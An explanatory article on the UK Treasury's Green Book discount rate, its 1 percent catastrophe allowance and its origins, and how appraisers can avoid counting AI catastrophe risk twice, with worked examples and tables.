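# The UK Green Book discount rate and double counting of AI catastrophe risk

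## What is the Green Book discount rate made of?

The Green Book is guidance from HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, on appraisal, the process by which officials weigh the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to meet a government objective. Departments must follow it for any proposal that involves significant public spending, and they also use it for new regulations. It sets a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost or benefit loses weight for each year that it lies in the future. From 2003 until October 2026 the rate was 3.5 percent a year, of which 1 percentage point was an allowance for catastrophe. When a proposal concerns the dangers of artificial intelligence, the appraiser may also want to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe separately, which could count the same risk twice. An AI catastrophe here means any extreme loss caused by AI, from a deep but survivable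 disaster to human extinction.

### What discounting does

Most public projects incur costs early and bring benefits later. To compare sums that fall in different years, officials multiply each one by a discount factor to get its present value, which is what it is worth today. In an example from the February 2026 edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, a benefit of £1,000 is worth the full £1,000 if it arrives in the year the proposal starts, and £842 if it arrives five years later. Officials remove inflation before they apply the discount. They then add up the present values of all the benefits, subtract those of the costs, and use the result to help rank the options.

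Governments discount partly because the people they serve prefer good things sooner, and partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. The rate doesn't affect total government spending. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, the two economists the Treasury appointed to review the rate, point out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) that the government fixes departmental budgets separately, so a change in the rate helps some projects only by hurting others. A lower rate favours flood defences, nuclear waste stores and other projects whose benefits are decades away over projects that pay off quickly.

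Before 2003 the Treasury based the discount rate on the return that the same money would have earned in the private sector. Under the 10 percent rate it adopted in 1969, £1 million arriving in 30 years would be worth about £57,000 today. The 2003 edition introduced the 3.5 percent rate and based it instead on society's preferences between present and future, so the Treasury named it the social time preference rate, or STPR.

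### The formula

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the February edition, sets out the sum:

STPR = δ + L + μg

3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%)

The table shows how much each part matters over a long period. Its last column gives the present value of £1 million in year 30 if that part were the whole discount rate.

| Part of the rate | Value per year | £1 million in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
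| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | £861,000 |
| Catastrophe allowance (L) | 1.0% | £741,900 |
| Wealth effect (μg) | 2.0% | £552,100 |
| All of them together | 3.5% | £356,300 |

The wealth effect is the largest part of the rate. It depends on g, the yearly growth in consumption per person, and μ (the elasticity of marginal utility), which measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. With μ at 1, a pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as well off. At 2 percent growth, consumption per person doubles in about 35 years, so a pound of benefit then counts for half as much as a pound now, even without any discount for impatience or catastrophe.

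Both μ and the growth rate are uncertain. HM Treasury lists estimates of μ from 1.0 to 1.5 and estimates of growth from 1.7 to 2.2 percent. Raising μ to 1.5 without changing growth would raise the discount rate to 4.5 percent. Freeman and Groom's review recommended a higher μ of 1.25 and slower growth of 1.5 percent. These two changes nearly cancel, giving a wealth effect of 1.875 percent, close to the Green Book's figure.

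The catastrophe allowance, L, covers unpredictable risks that officials do not normally include in an appraisal. The Treasury's example is disruption from a natural disaster unrelated to the proposal. According to the terms of reference for the latest review, HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), a high L means that society should consume relatively more in the near term, given the risk of bad shocks to come. The 1 percent figure goes back to the 2003 edition of the Green Book.

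Pure time preference, δ, discounts wellbeing solely because it comes later. It would apply even if nobody got richer and no disaster were possible. Everyday impatience combines this preference with other concerns. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026), the consultancy's chief executive, Matthew Taylor, observes that people want good things now and also worry that circumstances may change before the benefit arrives. Only the desire to have good things now belongs in δ. The worry is about risk, which the Treasury's formula accounts for separately.

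The Treasury adds δ and L into a single figure of 1.5 percent, which it labels "time preference". Freeman and Groom refuse to use the combined figure because they consider the two distinct concepts, and they have good reason to separate them. δ reflects how much a later person's wellbeing should count, which is largely a question of values, whereas L depends on how dangerous the world is, so evidence can show that an estimate of L is too high or too low.

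### The dispute over impatience

Freeman, Groom and Michael Spackman, in a 2018 report for the Treasury, put the plausible range for δ at 0 to 1 percent. The Treasury uses 0.5 percent, the middle of that range. At 0.5 percent a year, the wellbeing of a person living 139 years from now counts half as much as that of a person living today. At 1 percent, it counts half as much after 70 years.

The argument for a positive δ is that people are impatient, and that a government spending their money should respect their preferences. Nearly everyone accepts this for choices within a single life. Someone who puts off a trip to the dentist trades their own later comfort for comfort now, and may be entitled to do so.

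The objection is that when a public project lasts a century, discounting benefits some people at the expense of others who have no say. Nicholas Stern made this case in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change. He concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible for decisions that transfer large amounts of wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. In February 2026 CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommended that the Treasury set δ to zero.

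Much of the disagreement is about whether δ should describe how people behave or set how a government ought to weigh one generation against another. Surveys of people's impatience are evidence on the descriptive question but provide hardly any on the ethical one. The Treasury compromised by keeping δ at 0.5 percent in the standard rate and requiring a second calculation without δ when an appraisal looks more than 50 years ahead. Freeman and Groom also recommended 0.5 percent in 2026.

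### A million pounds in year 30 and year 50

For the first 30 years, the discount factor in year t is 1 divided by 1.035 to the power t. By year 30 the divisor is about 2.81, so £1 million arriving then is worth £356,300 today. After year 30 the rate drops to 3 percent, and £1 million arriving in year 50 is worth £197,300 today.

Without L, the 1 percent allowance for catastrophe, the rate for the first 30 years would be 2.5 percent. The same £1 million in year 30 would then be worth about £476,700. L therefore reduces the present value of any benefit 30 years away by roughly a quarter.

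How much this matters depends on how far ahead officials look. HM Treasury sets a standard horizon of 60 years for infrastructure but only 10 for regulations. Over 10 years, L takes about 9 percent off a benefit. The discount rate would therefore have only a mild effect on an ordinary appraisal of an AI regulation, but the appraisal would leave out any harm the regulation prevents after year 10, unless officials agreed a longer horizon with the Treasury. For the dangers that some researchers attribute to AI, that cut-off could matter more than the choice of rate.

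### The variants

The February 2026 guidance contains three sets of rates.

| Years | Standard rate | Health and life | Standard rate without δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 1.286% | 2.57% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.071% | 2.14% |

All of them fall over time. HM Treasury attributes this to uncertainty about the future values of the parameters. To see why uncertainty lowers the rate, suppose the right rate is either 2 percent or 5 percent, with equal chances. For a benefit one year away, averaging the two discount factors gives the same answer as a single rate of about 3.5 percent. For a benefit 100 years away, the discount factor at 5 percent is close to zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the 2 percent case, and the equivalent single rate is about 2.65 percent.

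The health rate falls in proportion to the standard rate, with both dropping by one-seventh after year 30. If every component falls by the same proportion, the catastrophe allowance drops from 1 percent to about 0.86 percent after year 30 and about 0.71 percent after year 75.

The health discount rate applies to effects on people's health and lives, and it leaves out the wealth effect. An extra pound means less to a richer person, but an extra year of life does not, so there is no reason to discount it for growth. The health rate is therefore δ plus L, or 1.5 percent. Health benefits that officials value at £1 million in year 30 are worth £639,800 today, compared with £356,300 for other benefits of the same size. The catastrophe allowance, L, makes up two-thirds of the health rate but less than a third of the standard rate. Since the main benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would probably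 be lives saved, an appraiser of such a policy would mostly use the health rate.

The last column is the sensitivity test that the Treasury introduced in 2008, after Stern's review. When an appraisal runs beyond 50 years, officials calculate present values twice, once at the standard rate and once with δ removed, and report both results. For £1 million in year 50, the present values are £197,300 and £247,900. The difference of about £50,600 is an estimate of how much value impatience alone transfers from future people to present ones.

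The test keeps L, so someone who fully accepts Stern's ethical argument and gives no weight to impatience still uses a 3 percent rate that includes 1 percent for catastrophe. The Treasury offers no variant for domestic proposals that removes L. For overseas aid, it recognises that the probability of catastrophe differs between countries and sends officials to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office for advice on other rates.

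### The cut to 3 percent

In the Budget of 28 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a cut in the standard rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in Freeman and Groom's review in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. They also promised to review the rate every five years. At the new rate, £1 million in year 30 has a present value of about £412,000.

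The new 3 percent rate happens to equal the old rate without δ, but its parts are different. The revision also gave the risk term a new meaning, so the old rate still matters. For more than twenty years, the Treasury defined the old rate's 1 percent risk term as the allowance for catastrophe, and every present value reported in appraisals from that period includes that allowance.

The Treasury intended L for risks that an appraisal leaves out. It expects officials to estimate the risks that bear on their own proposal and include them in the costs and benefits. Whether an appraisal leaves out AI catastrophe depends on the proposal. An official appraising a new hospital would normally ignore it and let the 1 percent cover it along with every other disaster. An official appraising an AI safety policy would estimate the risk directly, because the policy is meant to reduce it, but the discount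 rate would still include the 1 percent allowance for catastrophe.

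## How does a risk of catastrophe become part of a discount rate?

A future benefit has value only if people are still there to receive it. A 10 percent chance that a catastrophe will end society first reduces the benefit's expected value by 10 percent, even for an official who cares about later people as much as present ones. If the risk is the same every year, the reduction grows over time as an ordinary discount does. The Treasury could therefore add 1 percent for catastrophe to 0.5 percent for impatience.

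### The derivation

Take a society with no impatience at all. If it were certain to last, its total welfare would be the sum of its wellbeing in every year. If it might end, each year's wellbeing counts only in proportion to the survival probability, S(t), which is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by year t. Writing u(t) for wellbeing in year t:

Expected welfare = S(0)u(0) + S(1)u(1) + S(2)u(2) + …

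The years after a catastrophe add nothing to this sum, because nobody is alive to have any wellbeing.

The survival probability depends on the hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose h is 2 percent. Society has a 98 percent chance of surviving the first year and a 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.0 percent, chance of surviving the first two. Its chance of surviving ten years is 0.98 to the power 10, or 81.7 percent. The chance of a catastrophe within the decade is therefore 18.3 percent rather than 20 percent, because a society that ends in year 3 does not face the risk in year 4.

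Economists usually replace the repeated multiplication with a smooth curve, S(t) = exp(−ht), which gives 81.9 percent for the same ten years. Impatience has the same shape: a society that discounts wellbeing at a rate δ multiplies the wellbeing of year t by exp(−δt). For a society that is both impatient and at risk, the two factors multiply, so their exponents add:

exp(−δt) × exp(−ht) = exp(−(δ + h)t)

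The hazard therefore raises the discount rate by exactly h. A benefit ten years away loses about 18 percent of its value whether δ is 2 percent and the hazard is zero, or δ is zero and the hazard is 2 percent. The wealth effect multiplies the value of a pound by roughly exp(−μgt), so the full rate is δ + h + μg, which is the Green Book's formula with h in place of L.

On this reading, the 1 percent allowance cuts £1 million in year 30 to £741,900 because it assumes roughly a 74 percent chance that society will still exist by then. The annual risks from independent hazards can be added, since the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each. A single rate can therefore cover pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, and an appraiser can add a separate rate for AI, as long as the first does not already include it.

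Small yearly hazards turn into large risks over a century.

| Hazard per year | Catastrophe within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.7% | 6.8% | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| 1.0% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 2.0% | 18.3% | 45.5% | 86.7% |

A survival probability can also be converted into a yearly hazard. If the chance of surviving T years is S(T), the constant yearly hazard is −ln S(T) divided by T, where ln is the natural logarithm. Freeman and Groom apply this to the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 suggestion that humanity had about an even chance of surviving the century, which gives a hazard of about 0.7 percent a year. They call such figures substantive beliefs about existential risk. That seems right, since including a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction in a discount rate implies that humanity will probably not survive the next 100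 years.

### From one person's death to the end of society

The idea began with individuals. According to *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011), the economist Irving Fisher pointed out that people discount future rewards partly because they may die before they can enjoy them. Menahem Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, put this into a mathematical model of saving, in which a person weights the enjoyment of consumption at each future age by the probability of being alive then, as well as by ordinary impatience. The chance of dying adds to the person's discount rate, as h does above.

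Yaari was then a doctoral student at Stanford and, as *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari* recounts, the first economist to bring annuities into the standard model of lifetime saving. An annuity pays an income for as long as its owner lives. Because those who die early leave their money to those who live longer, a fairly priced annuity pays more than a bank deposit, and the extra return equals the chance of dying. For people who can buy fair annuities, that extra return cancels the incentive to spend sooner in case they die. A whole society cannot do this because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no survivors to collect, so the risk stays in the social discount rate.

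A second difference between a person and a society is that when one person dies, others are alive to use the hospital or the railway. Freeman and Groom illustrate this with two societies whose populations and living standards are identical and constant. In one, everybody dies at 65 and a newborn replaces them; in the other, this happens at 70. Wellbeing is the same in both at every date. But a discount rate based on individual deaths would be higher in the society where people die at 65, only because its future benefits are more likely to go to someone not yet born. They conclude that the only survival probability that belongs in a social discount rate is that of society as a whole. A project that lengthens people's lives should count the extra years as benefits.

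Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal extended the reasoning from one life to a whole economy in a 1974 paper on exhaustible resources such as oil. The uncertain event in their paper was the arrival of a technology that would replace the resource. They showed that a planner who does not know the arrival date can proceed as if the technology will never come, provided that the planner adds the yearly chance of its arrival to the discount rate on wellbeing. This works only if the old economy's remaining capital and oil become worthless when the technology arrives, so that no earlier decision can make life afterwards better or worse. Their 1979 book *Economic Theory and Exhaustible Resources* applied the argument to extinction, and suggested that a planner might discount future wellbeing without being short-sighted, because future generations might not exist.

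Stern relied on this argument in his 2006 review. He held that the chance of extinction was the only sound ethical reason to discount future wellbeing, and he treated extinction as a random event with a 0.1 percent probability every year. He called this probability δ, which confused many readers because economists are used to reading δ as impatience. In the Green Book's terms, his δ was zero and his L was 0.1 percent.

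Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year was rough. It implies a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century, which he thought seemed high, while Rees's even odds imply a hazard seven times as large. One respondent to Freeman and Groom's 2026 survey said the 0.1 percent seemed to come out of thin air. The choice matters a great deal over long periods. If the discount rate consisted only of this hazard, £1 million in year 100 would be worth about £905,000 today at Stern's 0.1 percent and about £370,000 at the Green Book's 1 percent.

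### When the shortcut works

Freeman and Groom warn that adding a hazard to the discount rate is valid only if the hazard is "constant, exogenous and memoryless". Exogenous means that no government decision can alter it. Memoryless means that having survived so far doesn't change the chance of surviving next year. The derivation also assigns zero value to the years after the catastrophe. In all, five conditions must hold before an official can add a hazard to the rate.

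- The hazard is the same every year. If the danger lasts only a decade, a constant rate goes on shrinking benefits long after the danger has passed.
- The project cannot change the hazard. If it can, the official has fixed in advance the very probability that the project is meant to lower, and its main benefit never enters the sum.
- The catastrophe destroys everything. If it leaves people alive but poorer, the project's benefits may be worth more to them than before, and the shortcut values those benefits at nothing.
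- Nothing after the event has value. If society recovers, a seed bank or a nuclear waste store becomes useful again, and the shortcut leaves out all of that later use.
- Every option faces the same hazard. If officials compare a project in a stable country with one in a country close to war, a single rate will flatter the project in the more dangerous place.

A policy to prevent AI catastrophe violates the second condition by design, and a survivable AI disaster would violate the third. Even an appraisal of something unrelated to AI, such as a bridge, could violate the first. Suppose the hazard from AI is 2 percent a year for ten years and then zero, because by then people have either lost control of the technology or learned to manage it. The chance of reaching year 50 is 81.7 percent. An official who adds 2 percent to the discount rate for all 50 years assumes a chance of 36.4 percent,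 and so values the bridge's benefits in year 50 at less than half their correct value.

Disagreement about the size of the hazard has a similar effect. Suppose the hazard is constant but equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 3 percent a year. The average, 1.55 percent, is the right figure for the first year. Over a century, though, the chance of survival is 90.5 percent at the lower hazard and 5.0 percent at the higher. These average 47.7 percent, which corresponds to a constant hazard of only 0.74 percent a year. People who survived the century could also be about 95 percent confident that the hazard had been 0.1 percent all along. An official who is unsure of the hazard should therefore use a rate that falls with time, even if the true hazard never changes, for much the same reason that the Treasury's own schedule falls.

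Freeman and Groom accept including a small background hazard in the discount rate if policy can't affect it. If the danger changes over time, responds to policy or moves with people's incomes, they want officials to model it directly.

### Competing risks

Anyone who models AI catastrophe directly needs a probability, and will usually find it in a forecast such as "a 10 percent chance by 2100". This differs from a hazard rate, which is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in a given year if nothing has ended society before then. A careful forecast of the total chance by a date already allows for the possibility that a pandemic or a nuclear war ends society first. Statisticians call these competing risks, because if one happens, the other no longer can.

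Suppose 1,000 identical societies each face a hazard of 2 percent a year from AI and 1 percent a year from everything else, which is the background risk. Both figures are high so that the effect is easy to see. After 50 years, about 223 societies survive, AI has ended 518, and other catastrophes have ended 259. Without the other catastrophes, AI would have ended 632. The difference of 114 is the number of societies that AI would have destroyed within the 50 years if something else had not destroyed them first.

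A well-informed forecaster in this world would therefore estimate a 51.8 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within 50 years. An official can misuse this estimate in two ways.

One mistake is to convert the 51.8 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within 50 years into a yearly hazard with the logarithm formula, which assumes AI is the only danger. This gives about 1.46 percent a year instead of the true 2 percent. An official who then adds the background risk of 1 percent a year will calculate a 29 percent chance of surviving the 50 years, when the correct figure is 22 percent.

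The other mistake is to spread the 51.8 percent over the 50 years in which the catastrophe might happen, and then discount each year's share at a rate that includes the background risk. The forecast has already allowed for the societies that other disasters destroyed, so the official removes them a second time. In this example the 51.8 percent shrinks to about 43 percent, before any discount for impatience or growth. This counts the background risk twice and makes the danger from AI look smaller than it is.

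How much this matters depends mainly on the size of the background risk. Suppose the AI hazard is 0.2 percent a year. With no other danger, the chance of an AI catastrophe within 50 years would be 9.5 percent. With Stern's background risk of 0.1 percent a year it is 9.3 percent, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty of any such forecast. With the Green Book's 1 percent it is 7.5 percent, about a fifth lower than with no background risk.

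An official who wants to recover AI's hazard from the forecast also needs the forecaster's estimate of the total chance of catastrophe from all causes. If the hazards are constant, AI's share of the total chance is also its share of the total hazard. In the case with the 1 percent background hazard, the total chance over 50 years is 45.1 percent, which implies a combined hazard of 1.2 percent a year. AI accounts for 7.5 of the 45.1 percentage points, or one-sixth, and one-sixth of 1.2 percent is the original 0.2 percent.

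## What does the one percent for catastrophe stand for, and where did it come from?

Before adding an AI hazard to the Green Book's 1 percent, an official needs to know which dangers the 1 percent already covers. The Treasury has given several answers since 2003 without changing the number. Most of the evidence it cited came from death rates, which are a very poor guide to how often societies end.

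### The definition since 2003

The 3.5 percent rate replaced an old rate of 6 percent, which the new Green Book "unbundled", according to a ministerial statement of January 2003 in Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament. In practice, the old rate had often allowed for other things besides time. One of these was officials' habitual optimism about their own projects, which the new edition corrected for separately. By contrast, the catastrophe allowance, L, combined several risks in one number.

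In 2003 the Treasury defined L as the likelihood of an event so devastating that it would eliminate all returns from a project, or change them radically and unpredictably. Freeman and Groom reproduce its examples, which are natural disasters, major wars, and technological advances that make a project obsolete too early. A war could end the state, whereas an invention that makes a power station obsolete would kill no one and probably make people richer. The definition covers both an AI disaster that kills everyone and an AI product that makes a government call centre obsolete.

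In *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting*, the Treasury's response to Stern, Lowe (2008) explained why the Treasury's figure was ten times Stern's 0.1 percent for extinction. Besides extinction, L allows for unforeseen changes in political priorities, and for changes in the economy, society and technology that officials do not model in an appraisal. Lowe thought these factors mattered for typical public spending but were largely irrelevant to Stern's study of climate change. Lowe seems to have had in mind events like the railway closures of the 1960s, which followed the spread of the car. If the Treasury accepted Stern's figure for extinction, nine-tenths of L was for something other than extinction.

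By the 2018 edition, the definition had become milder, with the wording about unpredictable risks that the Treasury still used in 2026. Its examples were "disruptions" from natural disasters or rapid technological change, and it no longer listed major wars. The Treasury also said that L included a small premium for systemic risk, because projects usually bring larger benefits when the country is richer.

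In February 2026 HM Treasury dropped obsolescence from the examples, kept natural disasters and the premium, and described the 1 percent as the assumed "probability of catastrophic risk". That description doesn't fit the premium, which is compensation for bearing a risk, not a probability. The Treasury also didn't explain why L stayed at 1 percent after it removed obsolescence.

### The four sources

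The 1 percent rested on four sources, which the Treasury cited in a footnote in 2003 and Lowe repeated in 2008. They were a 1987 estimate by Erhun Kula, a 1992 paper by the economist David Newbery, a 1995 background paper on the UK discount rate by David Pearce and David Ulph, and *A Social Time Preference Rate for Use in Long-term Discounting* (2002), which the consultancy Oxera wrote for three government departments.

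| Source | Estimate of L | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kula, 1987 | 1.2% | The yearly death rate, 1.18% in 1975 |
| Newbery, 1992 | 1.0% | A perceived risk of the end of mankind |
| Pearce and Ulph, 1995 | 1.2% | The yearly death rate |
| Oxera, 2002 | 1.1%, falling to 1.0% | The yearly death rate |

Kula argued that each member of the community discounts future wellbeing by the chance of not being alive to enjoy it, so the community should discount at its average death rate. Freeman and Groom reject this argument from individual mortality because other people will be there to use the hospital. The argument also describes individuals poorly, since if everyone alive today faced a constant 1 percent chance of dying each year, more than a third of them would still be alive in a century.

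Pearce and Ulph themselves questioned whether a person's rising risk of death should determine how a government weighs one year against another. They reported Newbery's figure as a rough estimate of the chance that mankind or society will end, and noted that dividing UK deaths by the UK population gives a similar number.

Oxera repeated Pearce and Ulph's point that the relevant survival chances are those of whole generations. It then took Newbery's 1 percent, noted that it was close to the ratio of deaths to population, and listed that ratio for four years: 1.11 percent in 1991, 1.02 percent in 2000, and projections of 0.98 percent for 2011 and 1.00 percent for 2021. From these it concluded that L was 1.1 percent at the time and would soon be 1 percent. (The 1.1 percent was really the 1991 rate. By 2000, on Oxera's own figures, it had already fallen.)

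The letter L also seems to come from this literature. In Oxera's version of the formula, which follows Pearce and Ulph, L is the rate of change in "life chances", and it has a minus sign because worsening life chances raise the discount rate. The Treasury kept the letter but made it stand for catastrophe.

The four sources give figures between 1.0 and 1.2 percent, but three of them measure the same thing, the British death rate, which was bound to be near 1 percent. The fourth measures something else and happens to give a similar figure. Freeman and Groom call the similarity misleading. A society with a 1 percent death rate could last for ever if births replaced deaths.

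The only support for a society-wide hazard of 1 percent is Newbery's estimate of perceived risk. Rees's 0.7 percent a year adds little support, because his wording covered more than extinction. He gave civilisation no better than even odds of reaching 2100 "without a serious setback", and people can survive a serious setback. His hazard for extinction alone must have been lower than 0.7 percent.

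### One percent as a chance of extinction

If L were the yearly chance that society ends, society would have a 36.6 percent chance of surviving the next 100 years at the Treasury's figure and a 90.5 percent chance at Stern's. On average, it would last about a century at the Treasury's figure and about a thousand years at Stern's.

If L falls in proportion to the rest of the rate under the declining schedule, the chance of surviving the century rises slightly, to about 42 percent.

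History is only a weak check on the 1 percent figure. If society had faced a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year since 1066, its chance of reaching 2026 would have been about 1 in 15,000, so the annual risk was almost certainly much lower for most of that time. The period since nuclear weapons first appeared in 1945 is less informative, because a society facing a 1 percent annual risk would have had a 44 percent chance of surviving those 81 years. Our survival since then is therefore poor evidence against the figure.

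Freeman and Groom think 1 percent is rather large for an existential risk, and the evidence the Treasury cited seems to support them. Lowe's wider reading is more plausible over a century. It takes 1 percent a year to mean a roughly 63 percent chance that something unforeseen will eliminate or radically change a project's returns within 100 years, which seems believable for a road or hospital that opens this year. But the 1 percent then mainly describes risks to projects rather than to society, so an official can't use it as a background risk of catastrophe.

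### Three effects in one number

Freeman, Groom and Spackman (2018) acknowledged the mixture in *Social Discount Rates for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, where they called L a "practical short-cut" and thought that some of its contents strictly belonged outside the discount rate. One was the risk that officials overlook something in almost every project. They remarked that few appraisals would have considered that a Japanese tsunami might lead Germany to shut nuclear power stations early, as happened after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Oxera, the firm behind one of the four sources, likewise described L as a mixture of different types of risk in *A formula for success* (2020).

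In 2026 Freeman and Groom took the mixture apart and found three effects, each of which needs different treatment.

Obsolescence is a risk to the project. If there is a chance that new technology will make a rail signalling system useless by year 20, the official should multiply the expected benefits in year 20 by the chance that it is still useful. Putting the risk in the discount rate reduces the benefits of every project at the same rate. L cuts year-30 benefits by 26 percent for both the signalling system and a sea wall that no invention is likely to replace.

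Only the part that represents a hazard to the whole of society belongs with impatience in the formula, since it affects every project at once. Freeman and Groom doubt that the Treasury has the sign right even for this part, because the possibility of extinction raises the discount rate but the possibility of a disaster that leaves people alive and poor lowers it.

The risk premium has a different source. Most projects pay off best when people are already well off and an extra pound does least good, so a risky benefit of this kind is worth less than a certain one. Freeman and Groom work out how large the premium could be. Take a project with expected benefits of £100 million in ten years' time, and a 95 percent chance that the true figure will lie between £50 million and £150 million. The standard deviation is then about £25 million, or 0.25 of the expected benefit. The standard deviation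 of yearly consumption growth is 2.8 percent, and μ is 1. If the project's benefits moved in perfect step with national consumption, the premium would be

1 × 0.25 × 0.028 ÷ √10 = 0.22% a year

The correlation cannot exceed 1, so 0.22 percent is an upper limit for this project. The calculation uses the square root of ten because good and bad years partly cancel over a decade.

As a rough division of L, Stern's 0.1 percent for extinction and the full 0.22 percent for the premium leave 0.68 percent. To justify the whole of L, obsolescence and other unforeseen failures would have to account for that remainder, making nearly one project in five worthless within 30 years. The Treasury never published such a split. In the summary of their review, Freeman and Groom note that L includes existential risk, mortality risk and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities".

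The mixture is a particular problem in the health discount rate, which omits the wealth effect but includes all of L. The premium in L exists only because an extra pound does less good as people get richer, which is the same wealth effect the Treasury left out. Freeman and Groom regard this as conceptually inconsistent.

A government can set a discount rate without the mixture, as France did. According to Freeman and colleagues, the French guidelines were compatible with an L of zero and gave a basic risk-free rate of 2.5 percent. French officials then added a premium based on the project's risk, bringing the rate for an average project to 4.5 percent.

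### Does impatience already include the risk?

The Green Book adds L to δ, the discount for impatience, so the sum will be too large if the estimate of δ already includes some risk. How likely this is depends on where δ comes from.

One method is to infer it from saving. Suppose savers accept a return of 3.5 percent after inflation while consumption grows by 2 percent a year and μ is 1. The wealth effect explains 2 points of the return. The remaining 1.5 points cover everything else that makes people want their money sooner, including the chance that they will die before they can spend it. Freeman and Groom cite research by Rawley Heimer and colleagues, who found that younger people tend to underestimate their chances of survival and older people tend to overestimate them. A young person who saves little may therefore be pessimistic about survival rather than impatient.

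Oxera records that the Treasury's 2002 figure for δ and L together was 1.3 to 1.5 percent, which came from work on savings by the economist Maurice Scott. Oxera also took from Scott a figure of 0.5 percent for δ without any risk to life. Adding 1 percent for deaths gives 1.5 percent, the top of the Treasury's range, so the original sum probably did not count mortality twice. But the Treasury's figure for catastrophe was roughly the rate inferred from savers' behaviour minus impatience, and those savers were more likely to be worrying about their own deaths than about the end of society.

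More recent evidence for δ comes from a survey of nearly 200 economists that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018. The median answer was 0.5 percent and the most common answer was zero. Freeman and colleagues observed that these answers typically reflected catastrophic risk to the economy as well as impatience. If so, the survey's 0.5 percent corresponds to δ plus the catastrophe part of L, and adding the full 1 percent counts some catastrophe risk twice. In 2026 Freeman and Groom nevertheless cited the same median to support a δ of 0.5 percent that excludes mortality and extinction.

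Their own survey suggests that the overlap is small. It asked about δ and L separately, so respondents had no need to include catastrophe risk in their figure for impatience, and the median for δ was again 0.5 percent. The two surveys drew on different people, so this isn't a clean comparison. In any case, the overlap can't be larger than δ itself unless true impatience is negative. Removing the full 0.5 percentage points from the discount rate would raise the present value of a benefit in year 30 by about 16 percent.

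The danger of double counting would be greater if the Treasury took δ from financial markets. Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus set δ at 1 percent in the 2023 version of DICE, a model of the economics of climate change, so that the model's returns would roughly match those in the market. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues needed 1.546 percent to do this with a different model. Freeman and Groom point out that when δ is calculated as whatever is left over, it cannot be distinguished from a mistake about growth, tax or risk elsewhere in the model. Adding L to such a figure could count some risk twice, and nobody could tell how much.

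### What economists would choose now

The 2026 survey asked what L should be.

| Group | Respondents | Median L |
|---|---|---|
| UK academics | 22 | 0.70% |
| Recruited through social media | 17 | 0.75% |
| Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis | 12 | 0.28% |
| Academic experts | 9 | 1.00% |
| All outside government | 60 | 0.85% |
| Government | 8 | 0.01% |
| Everyone | 68 | 0.70% |

The counts are for the question on δ, and the numbers answering varied slightly from one question to the next.

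The government figure is probably wrong. Freeman and Groom asked respondents to write 2 percent as "2", and they warn that some who wrote "0.01" may have meant 1 percent. Another respondent wrote "0.011" and may well have meant the 1.1 percent risk premium that the US government adopted in 2023. Errors like these can only lower the medians, so the true medians may be closer to 1 percent.

The respondents disagreed widely. One called 1 percent "ridiculously small" and wanted at least 6 percent, arguing that stock market investors earn a 5 percent premium before any allowance for catastrophe. Another wanted less than 1 percent, to avoid penalising long-term public investment. Both were arguing about a reward for bearing risk, and Freeman and Groom present the answers as views on a risk premium. The medians are therefore not evidence that economists think the chance of catastrophe is 0.7 or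 0.85 percent a year. Freeman and Groom recommended keeping the 1 percent, but gave a different justification for it.

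## Does adding AI risk to the appraisal of an ordinary project count it twice?

Most public projects, such as a new railway, do not affect the chance that AI ends society, but their benefits would stop if it did. An official who takes that danger seriously may want to reduce the railway's expected benefits. This would count the danger twice to the extent that the 1 percent catastrophe allowance, L, already covers AI risk.

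### A railway in year 30

Suppose a railway will bring £100 million of benefits in year 30. At the 3.5 percent discount rate, they are worth £35.6 million today. An official thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI will not have ended society by then, so she multiplies by 0.9 and gets £32.1 million. This is equivalent to raising the rate to about 3.86 percent.

If L already contains the official's estimate of AI risk, the right answer is £35.6 million, and the extra multiplication wrongly subtracts £3.6 million from the railway's value. If L covers only other risks, such as pandemics and asteroids, the right answer is £32.1 million. If L contains some AI risk but less than the official's estimate, the right answer lies between the two.

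The general rule is to split L into a part for AI and a part for everything else, and to enter each once:

L = L(other) + L(AI)

Value today = benefit if society survives × chance that AI has not ended it × discount factor at the rate δ + L(other) + μg

The official removes L(AI) from the rate before adding a separate estimate. The table shows this calculation for the railway, with the official's 90 percent unchanged.

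| AI hazard already in L | Rate without it | Correct value | Error from multiplying by 0.9 but keeping 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | £32.1 million | None |
| 0.1% a year | 3.4% | £33.0 million | £0.9 million too low |
| 0.2% a year | 3.3% | £34.0 million | £1.9 million too low |
| 0.35% a year | 3.15% | £35.5 million | £3.4 million too low |

A 90 percent chance of surviving 30 years corresponds to a hazard of 0.35 percent a year, so in the bottom row L already includes all of the AI risk the official estimates. The value there is £35.5 million rather than £35.6 million only because the Green Book compounds once a year and the hazard formula compounds continuously. L could also include more AI risk than the official estimates. If the full 1 percent were for AI, the official would discount at 2.5 percent, multiply by 0.9 and value the railway at £42.9 million.

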